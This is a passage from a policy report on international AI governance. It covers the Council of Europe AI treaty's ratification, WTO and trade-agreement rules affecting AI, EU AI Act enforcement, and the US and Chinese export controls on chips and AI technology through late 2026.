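| Penalising | Nothing for a breach of the treaty's rules on AI | Any equivalent of authorised retaliation |
| Giving states a reason to join | Exchange of information, a seat at the Conference and perhaps a better reputation | A benefit, such as market access, that other parties could withdraw |

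The last row may show the most serious problem. A country outside the Council of Europe would have to contribute to the Conference's costs. Any party can leave with about three months' notice and would lose little by doing so.

The treaty is also less open than the word "global" in its preamble suggests. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the eleven other states that helped negotiate it can sign now. Once it is in force, the Council of Europe can invite other states, including China, India and Brazil, but only if every existing party agrees.

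### One ratification out of five

The EU ratified the treaty at a meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as reported in European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories and one ratification.

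For the treaty to enter into force, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not itself a member. Its 27 countries are members, but none has signed separately. Unless one does, the three must come from the 19 members outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the UK. Once both requirements are met, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four more signatories, including three members, had ratified on 5 December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

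Some websites have reported that the treaty already has enough ratifications to enter into force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) said that it did and that it would enter into force that November. The update listed the UK, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified, but the UK and Norway had only signed, and France had not signed in its own name. The Council of Europe's own publicity could cause similar confusion because it counts "all G7 members" among the signatories. Four of the seven have signed themselves, while France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU.

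Switzerland shows why ratification takes time even when a government wants it. It decided in February 2025 to ratify the treaty and signed it in March. Before it can ratify, it needs a law covering transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Public consultation on the draft is planned for spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from OFCOM, the Swiss communications office.

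It is not unusual for this kind of treaty to go two years without entering into force. The Council of Europe's data protection convention opened for signature in 1981, entered into force in 1985 and eventually gained 55 parties. But AI changes much faster than data protection law did in the early 1980s, so a delay of the same length would do more harm.

### What the EU's declaration adds

The EU chose the stricter option for private companies. It declared that it will use the AI Act to apply the treaty's main duties to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. This includes American developers selling in Europe, but the AI Act already covers them, so the declaration gives companies no new set of rules to follow.

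The EU's declaration turns part of its domestic policy into an international promise. Once the treaty is in force, other parties could object if the EU stopped regulating companies adequately, but they would have no tribunal to hear the objection. The EU could amend its declaration, but it would still have a duty to address the risks from companies. The promise therefore has some legal content, though less than the AI Act.

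### Signing without ratifying

The US and the UK signed the treaty on the first day, and Japan and Canada signed on 11 February 2025. None of the four has ratified it, so its duties do not bind them. They do not have to report to the Conference, and a person harmed by an AI system cannot rely on the treaty against them. None has declared how it would treat private companies, which it need not do until it ratifies.

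A signature alone has a small legal effect. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification should not act to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. The duties in this treaty are so general that it would be hard to prove a government had violated that obligation. The US could end the obligation by announcing that it will not ratify, as it did with the treaty on the International Criminal Court in 2002.

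Ratification works differently in each country. An American president would normally need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The British government must put the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which the House of Commons can object and delay ratification. Japan's government needs the approval of its parliament, the Diet. Canada's cabinet can ratify the treaty, though it usually presents treaties to the House of Commons first. It also needs Parliament to change any law that conflicts with them.

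American ratification looks unlikely for now. The Biden administration signed the treaty, but five months later its successor refused to endorse even the non-binding Paris summit declaration. If the US did ratify, it could use the treaty's only permitted reservation, which is for countries with federal systems. It would still have to apply the treaty to the federal government. Where the states have jurisdiction and the federal government cannot require them to legislate, it would have to inform them of the provisions and encourage them to act.

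The US ratified an earlier Council of Europe treaty, the Convention on Cybercrime, in 2006, five years after signing it. That treaty now has more than 70 parties. It helps their police obtain electronic evidence from other countries, a practical benefit that governments outside the treaty don't get, while the AI treaty offers American officials nothing comparable.

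## Trade law and trade agreements applied to AI

Trade law has tribunals and penalties, while the Council of Europe's treaty on AI has no tribunal. Very few trade rules mention AI, but trade law still affects much of what governments do about it, because companies sell chips, robots and chatbot subscriptions across borders, and a government that restricts those sales may have to defend itself before a WTO panel.

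### Goods, services and products in between

The rules that apply depend mostly on how a product reaches the customer. Chips and robots are goods, so the GATT's tariff ceilings and equal-treatment rule cover them. Members of the WTO's 1996 Information Technology Agreement, expanded in 2015, have also promised to charge no tariffs on computers and most chips.

A chatbot subscription is probably a service, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is looser than the rules for goods. Each member lists the sectors in which it promises access to foreign firms and may keep the rest closed. Most members wrote their lists in the 1990s, using a 1991 classification that has no entry for chatbots. This makes some AI products hard to classify, such as diagnoses that a hospital buys online from a foreign AI company. If a government has opened its market to computer services but not to medical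 services, blocking the product could break its promises or be within its rights, depending on which kind of service the product is considered to be.

A country's existing trade commitments can cover services that nobody had in mind when they were made. In 2003, Antigua and Barbuda filed a WTO complaint about American laws against online gambling. The US said it had never meant to open its gambling market, but its commitments listed "other recreational services", and in 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that this included gambling over the internet. Arbitrators later allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. A government that wanted to keep out foreign AI services could similarly find that its existing commitments cover them.

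The distinction between goods and services matters for safety rules because the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers only goods. It applies to a country's safety requirements for surgical robots that use AI, but requirements for a model that runs on a server abroad fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), whose rules on technical standards are much less detailed. Most people use frontier models over the internet, so the TBT agreement, the most developed part of WTO law on product safety, may not cover those models. Downloaded software could count as either a good or a service, and WTO members have never settled which.

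### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

Under the TBT agreement, a government may regulate products for reasons such as safety or national security, but must not restrict trade more than necessary. Where a relevant international standard exists, the government must use it as a basis for its rules, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. If a rule follows the standard and serves one of the aims the agreement names, a panel will presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can try to prove otherwise.

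A dispute over tinned fish shows how trade law can give a voluntary standard legal weight. The EU allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as "sardines", which excluded a Pacific species that Peru exported. A voluntary international food standard allowed names such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the Appellate Body ruled against the EU because it had not based its regulation on that standard, and the EU changed its rules the following year.

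The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, and review and improve how it does all this. An auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. But the standard doesn't limit what a model may do or how often it may fail, so a certified company could still sell a dangerous model.

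The legal weight of ISO/IEC 42001 is uncertain because it concerns the management of organisations, whereas the TBT agreement concerns the characteristics of products and the related ways of making them. If a country required every seller of AI medical devices to have a management system, a complainant could plausibly argue that the country should have based the requirement on ISO/IEC 42001. The argument would be much weaker against a rule on the devices' error rates. The EU would also have a reasonable defence for departing from the standard, because its AI Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights, while the standard lets organisations set many of their own objectives. European standards bodies are therefore writing a separate standard for the Act.

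The WTO does not write standards itself, but its Technical Barriers to Trade committee has six principles for how others should develop them, meant to keep the process fair, inclusive and transparent, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). Nearly every country can join the international standards organisations, which makes them more open than the G7. But officials at the committee's November 2026 meeting heard that poorer countries often lack the money and experts to take part. A standard written mostly by a few rich countries and their companies could then count against a poorer country in a dispute.

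Members must also notify each other of draft technical regulations that differ from international standards and could significantly affect trade, early enough to consider comments. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, about two and a half years before adopting it, which suggests it thought the TBT agreement might apply. A member that objects to another's rule can raise a "specific trade concern" in the committee. Members discussed 79 of these in November 2026, and the UK, Australia and Canada reported progress with Indonesia over its halal law. The committee cannot order anyone to change a law, and China has kept its main laws on cybersecurity and encryption despite years of questions from other members. But governments have to explain their rules in the committee's discussions, which is more than the OECD or UNESCO texts on AI require.

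### China's complaint about American chips

The one dispute that directly tests WTO law on AI concerns an attempt to restrict the technology. In October 2022 the US limited exports of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines to China. China requested consultations on 12 December, in case DS615.

According to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China relied on four WTO agreements: the GATT and the agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. Its two most important claims, both under the GATT, are that the US treats exports to China worse than exports to other members, and that it limits exports by means other than duties or taxes, which the GATT generally forbids. China also complained about how the US publishes and administers its rules.

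*Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) shows that the complaint goes well beyond chips. China said the American control list covered 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international arrangements, and that traders might need up to 29 steps to comply. It objected that the rules applied to some goods made outside the US with American technology, forcing other countries to follow American policy. It also accused the US of trying to hold back China's civilian industry to keep a technological lead. China has expanded the complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. By then it could point out that American officials were to presume approval for some exports to other countries but not for those to China.

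The US disputes that the WTO should handle China's complaint about US chip controls. Adam Hodge, a spokesman for the US Trade Representative (USTR), said the controls concerned national security and the WTO was "not the appropriate forum", as quoted in TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022). When Taiwan asked to join the consultations, citing its companies' 26 per cent share of world chip revenue in 2021, USTR reserved the same position in its reply.

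### How panels read the security exception

The GATT's security exception covers action that a government "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. The two that could apply to chips are trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military and action taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". The US argues that the words "it considers" apply to the whole clause, so a government satisfies the exception by invoking it.

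In 1949, governments largely accepted that each country judges its own security needs, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls and lost the vote 17 to 1. WTO panels have since rejected that view. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, the panel held that it had the power to decide whether an emergency existed. If one does, the government has wide freedom to choose its response, but it must act in good faith, and the response must have at least a plausible connection to the security interest.

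| Case | What the government had done | What the panel decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) | Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory | The conflict with Ukraine was an emergency, and Russia won | Members adopted the report |
| *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property* (2020) | Saudi Arabia kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers and did not prosecute a service that pirated its programmes | The emergency excused the first but had no plausible link to the second | Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two countries later ended the dispute |
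| *US – Steel and Aluminium* (2022) | The US put tariffs on imported metals | A worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency | The US appealed to the empty Appellate Body |
| *US – Origin Marking* (2022) | The US required goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China" | Tension over Hong Kong was not serious enough | The US appealed to the empty Appellate Body |

The Hong Kong ruling weakens any American claim that rivalry with China alone is an emergency. The military ground looks stronger, since advanced chips can help design weapons and train military AI. But the export controls also stop sales to civilian buyers, and a panel would have to decide how indirect a military use the exception covers. Jaffe calls the case a "surprisingly close call", both on whether the controls break the basic trade rules and on whether the exception would justify them.

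China has apparently decided not to seek a ruling. It could have asked for a panel once the 60 days for consultations ran out in February 2023, but Jaffe found that no panel had begun work, and USTR lists the case as pending. The most likely reason is that the US could appeal a defeat and leave the ruling without effect. A ruling that narrowed the exception could also make China's own export controls harder to defend.

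China has used the WTO for political pressure. In April 2023 it asked the US, Japan and the Netherlands to notify the organisation of an alleged agreement to restrict chip exports (Taipei Times, 2023). A complaint against Japan or the Netherlands could lead to a final ruling, because Japan and the EU take part in the substitute appeal arrangement. When the US extended its licence requirements in November 2026 to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil and two other countries, China called it economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to the state news agency Xinhua (蔺, 2026). Those five countries are also WTO members and could bring their own complaints.

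### Source code and the American retreat

Outside the WTO, the trade rule that bears most directly on AI concerns source code, the instructions that programmers write. Software companies feared that foreign governments would demand their code as a condition of entering a market and pass it to local competitors. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact in force since 2018, bans such demands for mass-market software. The 2020 agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) also protects algorithms expressed in source code.

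These clauses protect source code, which an AI regulator might want to see. The USMCA lets a regulator or court obtain code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. A regulator investigating a single biased hiring system could use this exception. It is less clear whether a government could require every developer to hand over its code before a model goes on sale, since that would not be an investigation of anything specific. Defenders of the clauses reply that an "inspection" can be routine, and that a government can also rely on general exceptions. For frontier AI, the clauses may matter less than either side thinks, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which nobody writes by hand and which may not count as source code.

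The US had promoted these clauses more than any other country, but in October 2023 it stopped supporting them in the WTO talks on electronic commerce. It also withdrew support for proposals on the free flow of data and on where companies may store it. The Biden administration wanted to leave room for Congress to regulate large technology companies. Business groups protested, while consumer and labour groups approved.

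The retreat was only partial, and it did not change the USMCA. In a trade agreement signed with the second Trump administration in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to require American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. The United States now seems to want other countries to make this promise.

### Clauses that mention AI

Trade agreements that name AI are rare and mostly recent. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, found a passing reference to AI in the China–Mauritius agreement of 2019 and the first separate AI article in a 2020 digital agreement between Australia and Singapore. They counted 18 agreements that deal with AI to some extent. They also quote WTO figures showing that only 2 per cent of regional trade and digital economy agreements had an explicit AI provision by October 2025. Most of these only commit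 governments to "endeavour" to cooperate, exchange information or promote responsible use.

The best-known AI provision in a trade agreement is in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020 and South Korea joined in 2024. Under its AI article, the parties must endeavour to promote ethical frameworks for the "trusted, safe and responsible use" of AI, and to take account of principles such as transparency and fairness. An annex excludes four articles from DEPA's own arbitration procedure, including those on data transfers and the location of computers, but not the AI article. A party could therefore take another to arbitration over AI, but it would be hard to win against a government that had published any sort of framework.

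DEPA's negotiators excluded the data articles, which contain firmer promises, from arbitration but left the AI article subject to it. They probably did this more because they thought the AI article carried little risk for them than because they were enthusiastic about AI safety.

Newer agreements follow much the same pattern. The EU and Singapore signed a digital trade agreement in May 2025 that bans forced transfers of source code, with an exception for regulators, and provides for binding dispute settlement. The agreement makes software easier to sell but does not require either side to make AI safe.

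| Agreement | Rule closest to AI | Does its dispute settlement cover the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | No forced transfer of source code for mass-market software | Yes |
| USMCA | The same for software generally, and for algorithms in the code | Yes |
| US–Japan digital agreement (2019) | Similar to the USMCA | No, because the agreement has no dispute procedure |
| DEPA | Governments endeavour to promote ethical AI frameworks | Yes, but the duty is too weak for a complaint to have much chance |
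| EU–Singapore digital agreement | No forced transfer of source code, with access for regulators | Yes |
| WTO members' Agreement on Electronic Commerce | No customs duties on electronic transmissions, and no article on AI or source code | Yes, once it enters into force |

### The end of the duty moratorium

In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", such as downloaded films and software. They renewed this moratorium at most ministerial conferences, but it was always soft law. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that the declarations fell outside the agreements that WTO panels can enforce. Even so, no member imposed such duties, perhaps mainly because they are hard to collect. Indonesia created a tariff category for some digital goods but did not charge duties on them.

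The moratorium lapsed at the Yaoundé conference in March 2026. By then the disagreement was fairly narrow. Brazil and Türkiye wanted the usual two-year extension, while the US wanted one until the end of 2030. India and South Africa had softened their earlier insistence that it expire. In May Türkiye said it would no longer block a temporary extension. In September the Third World Network reported uncertainty over whether the US would now accept two years. The General Council's October meeting again ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

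The practical effect on AI has been small so far. The moratorium no longer stops a government from taxing the import of a downloaded model, or perhaps the answers from a foreign chatbot, but the government would first have to work out what a transmission is worth and where it came from. Members never agreed whether the moratorium covered the content of a transmission or only the carrier. Twenty-three members promised each other to keep both free of duty from 8 May 2026, but their joint statement is also soft law.

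The Agreement on Electronic Commerce would make the same promise binding among its parties. Its 67 participants include China, the EU, Japan and the UK, but not the US, India or Brazil. The participants cover about 70 per cent of world trade, according to *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint statement published by Australia's foreign ministry. They failed to get the consensus needed to add the agreement to the WTO's rulebook, so at Yaoundé they decided to start without that consensus.

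The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) contains the text of the agreement. The agreement's preamble mentions the "safe and responsible development and use of digital technologies", but none of its provisions directly address this. Parties must have laws against online fraud and protect personal data. They need not open their markets to any AI service, and the usual WTO exceptions for safety and security apply.

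The parties to the agreement copied the WTO's dispute rules, put their own committee in place of the Dispute Settlement Body, and sent appeals to arbitration, so a loser cannot block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. On paper, 67 WTO members have designed a working version of the system that the US has disabled. But the copied rules refer only to this agreement, so the winner of a dispute could apparently retaliate only by suspending benefits under it. In its WTO dispute with the US over cotton, Brazil could threaten to suspend American patent rights, whereas a winner under this agreement might have little to threaten beyond duties on downloads from the losing country.

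The agreement needs 45 acceptances to enter into force. The EU's counts as 27, so 18 of the other 39 participants would be enough. The Swiss Federal Council is consulting the public until 28 January 2027. Participants and other WTO members are arguing about the agreement's status in the WTO. In July 2026 the US told the General Council that it was not a WTO agreement, while India and Pakistan objected to the use of WTO staff and institutions without members' consent, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the US criticised the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, for agreeing to hold governments' acceptances, and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

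### Are trade agreements the best available route?

Kushe and Mugdha consider a global AI treaty improbable and argue that governments should try out enforceable AI rules in bilateral free trade agreements. These agreements would define terms such as "high-risk AI system" and set dates by which "endeavour" clauses become binding. A joint committee would update the technical details and could conduct audits. Governments would tell each other about AI safety incidents, give notice of new chip controls except in urgent security cases, and allow cross-border access to the audit logs of high-risk systems.

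The main attraction of applying trade law to AI is that trade gives countries something to lose. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) estimated that AI could add almost 14 percentage points to the growth of world trade by 2040 if countries everywhere adopted it, but only about half that if adoption was uneven. For low-income countries, the figures were 18.1 and 6.5 points. Forecasts this far ahead are imprecise, but a government that expects gains of this kind has a reason to accept conditions in return for access.

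The objection is that trade law protects access to markets and treats safety as, at best, a justification for restricting that access. WTO rules mostly limit what governments may do to foreign products. A country that lets its developers build anything breaks none of the rules described above, while a country that restricts dangerous models may have to justify doing so. Source-code clauses are similarly one-sided, since they restrict regulators without placing any obligations on developers.

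Trade agreements can do more than their existing AI clauses do. The WTO's intellectual property agreement requires every member to protect patents and copyright, with limited allowances for poorer countries. The USMCA lets the US deny tariff benefits to goods from a Mexican factory that violates its workers' right to organise, and American officials have used this clause dozens of times. A similar clause could deny market access to a model whose developer had skipped agreed safety tests. But governments would first have to want it. Drug companies and film studios lobbied for the intellectual property rules, and American unions and their allies in Congress secured the labour clause. AI safety has no comparable lobby in trade negotiations, where technology companies are usually better represented.

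Trade negotiations are also slow. Governments announced the electronic commerce talks in January 2019, and the resulting agreement is still not in force, even though it avoids the hardest subjects. Bilateral deals can be quicker, but a large country can usually dictate the terms to a small one. The US and China, the two leading AI powers, have no free trade agreement with each other, so clauses negotiated bilaterally would cover the most important relationship, the one between them, only after covering their relations with other countries.

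## 2022 to 2026: national rules and export controls with effects abroad

Some governments have enforced AI rules abroad without needing a trade agreement or other countries' consent. The EU sets conditions for selling AI in its large market. The US controls much of the supply of advanced chips and decides who may have them. In October 2026, China proposed controls on exports of its own AI technology. These governments' rules carry penalties, which the summit declarations lacked.

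### Selling AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An American developer with no European office must comply once it sells subscriptions there. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents.

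Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order the developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a developer for refusing to answer its questions.

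According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, evaluators can even obtain source code. The article ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI, which seems right.

National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Much of their work has not begun because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the dates for those rules and for the newest ban.

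| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over those developers, and rules to help people recognise AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content |
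| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select staff (originally due in August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices (originally due in August 2027) |

The rules for frontier models therefore started on time, but job applicants rejected by a biased system must wait until the end of 2027 for the AI Act's main protections. The delay also slightly weakens the Council of Europe's treaty, because the EU plans to apply the treaty to companies through the Act.

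The Commission's main enforcement power works only on developers that want European customers, so the Commission has little power over a company that withholds its most capable model from Europe or keeps it for its own staff. The Act also exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Have other countries copied the AI Act?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad. Companies may follow the rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and governments may copy them into their own laws. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

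There is little evidence that governments are copying the AI Act. Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, writes in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the Act's hoped-for influence on international practice "has yet to materialize". In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (2025), Bayer also reported doubts about the EU's global influence and thought the Act was losing support even among EU officials. The decision to postpone part of the Act is unlikely to have increased its influence or support.

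South Korea is probably the best counterexample. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in setting special duties for "high-impact" systems and requiring large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a large developer.

The GDPR gave other governments a reason to copy it that the AI Act does not give them. Companies can send personal data from the EU much more easily to a country whose privacy law the Commission considers adequate, so Japan and South Korea stood to gain by strengthening theirs. Under the AI Act, each developer has to comply separately, and its home country gains little by passing a similar law. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would supply that incentive.

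The Act has probably had more effect on companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as Lawfare reports, though Meta refused. A developer is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for Europe, so a risk assessment written for Brussels may also cover the model that people use in Nairobi or Lima. This effect is hard to measure because several of these companies already had safety frameworks before the EU required anything of them. Companies can also release a product later in Europe or leave out some features there.

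### American control over chips

American companies, Nvidia above all, design most of the chips used to train frontier models, and the factories in Asia that make them depend on American technology. The US uses this dependence to apply its export rules to chips made abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules. Since October 2022 the US has tightened them "in fits and starts" to limit the compute available to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, and individuals can go to prison.

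In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licences and restricted exports of some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the export category for model weights.

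The same November regulation closed a gap. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in another country. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents computing power to a Chinese AI developer. Since 19 November 2026:

- A seller needs an American licence to supply the data centre with advanced chips if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries.
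- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that adds up the ratings of all the chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them. Data centres that work as one system count together.
- If the data centre takes on such customers later, it needs a licence for the change of use.
- If it was already serving them above the threshold, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

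The US also extended its general licence requirement for these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there would pass them to China. Qualifying companies headquartered in the US are exempt, so an American cloud provider in Kuala Lumpur can get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The rule took effect immediately, though the public has 60 days to comment.

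The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes China's developers as under pressure from both this rule and American AI companies that are trying to stop them from using American models to build their own. It is too early to measure the effect. Reuters reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) that the earlier controls had helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but that Chinese companies were finding ways around them.

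How strictly the US applies its controls also depends on its relations with China. An interagency panel approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, which restricts what sellers may supply to listed companies. But the administration held off listing them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A court would be expected to apply a rule regardless of timing.

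### Coalitions of suppliers

The US can't control the chip supply chain alone, because the most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. In 2023, after pressure from Washington, Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own export restrictions on chipmaking machines. Because so few companies make this equipment, the three governments could restrict its supply without a wider international agreement.

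The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a wider and looser coalition, in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined in February 2026. Members intend to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to depend less on suppliers that might cut them off. The declaration is soft law, with no tribunal and no agreed penalty for breaking it.

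Membership in Pax Silica offers limited protection from the US itself. Singapore had been a member for almost a year when the US added it to the list of countries that need chip licences. Pax Silica gave Singapore a place in the discussions but no way to challenge the decision, whereas in a multilateral regime it could have asked a panel whether the decision was allowed.

### China's proposed controls

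China's commerce and science ministries published a draft of their own export controls on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. It would ban exports of some technologies and require a licence for others.

The proposed bans cover AI that writes and mutates malicious software, and models trained on sensitive national data (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). The licence rules would apply to a large model if its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article). The rules also set tests for AI agents, such as whether a system can coordinate 60 or more of them at once. The Biden administration's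 rule on model weights also used the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, which the US formally dropped a month after China proposed it.

The controls would apply when a company installs a restricted model on servers abroad, but not when people abroad use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). Technology that is already public, through an open-source release or an academic paper, is exempt.

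The exemption covers many of China's best models because their weights are public. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the limit, but it ranks in the top ten, so it would need a licence if DeepSeek had not published its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, is not exempt because it is closed.

This is an odd way to prevent misuse, one of the ministry's stated aims, because a criminal can download a published model and remove its safeguards, whereas a closed model is easier to supervise. The ministry could answer that nobody can recall weights that are already public. For future open-source releases it proposes automatic licences, which would let companies export almost as soon as they applied, according to 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). But companies would still have to tell the government what they are about to release,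 and a later government could end automatic approval.

The Manus case helps explain the draft's timing. The company developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Under the draft, the export rules would apply from the start when a listed technology is transferred to a foreign owner.

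Public comments closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

### Who decides, who can appeal and who can hit back

| | Who writes the rules | Who can appeal | What the target's government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
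| WTO | The members, by consensus | Any member, although the appeals body is empty | Win a case and retaliate up to an approved amount |
| EU AI Act | EU governments and the European Parliament | The developer, in the EU's courts | Complain to the WTO, bargain or threaten tariffs |
| US chip controls | The US executive, under powers from Congress | A company refused a licence, within the Commerce Department. Congress has excluded most ordinary court review. | Complain to the WTO, bargain or restrict its own exports |
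| China's proposed controls | Two Chinese ministries | The companies involved, through administrative review or Chinese courts | The same |

Foreigners can comment on drafts in all three jurisdictions but have no vote. The EU offers by far the strongest protection, because its courts can cancel or reduce a fine. A Malaysian data-centre operator that thinks the US chip rule is unfair has to persuade the US government to change it.

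A foreign government can turn to the WTO, as China did over the chip controls, but retaliating on its own is more effective. On 29 September 2025 the US extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. Ten days later China announced controls on rare earths (metals used in electronics and magnets), with a similar 50 per cent ownership rule, according to Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. For the first time, China also required foreign companies to get its permission for some shipments between two other countries, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a ministry spokesman presented the measures partly as a response to the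 American rule.

The US and China agreed a truce about a month later. The US suspended its ownership rule and China suspended its new controls, though the law firm Pillsbury warned companies that the measures might return in 2026. Brazil had needed seven years to get permission to retaliate over cotton, and arbitrators limited the amount, whereas China retaliated in ten days and set its own limit. China could do this only because it dominates the supply of rare earths. A tribunal would matter most to countries like Thailand, which have no comparable leverage over the US.

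### Real penalties, separate blocs

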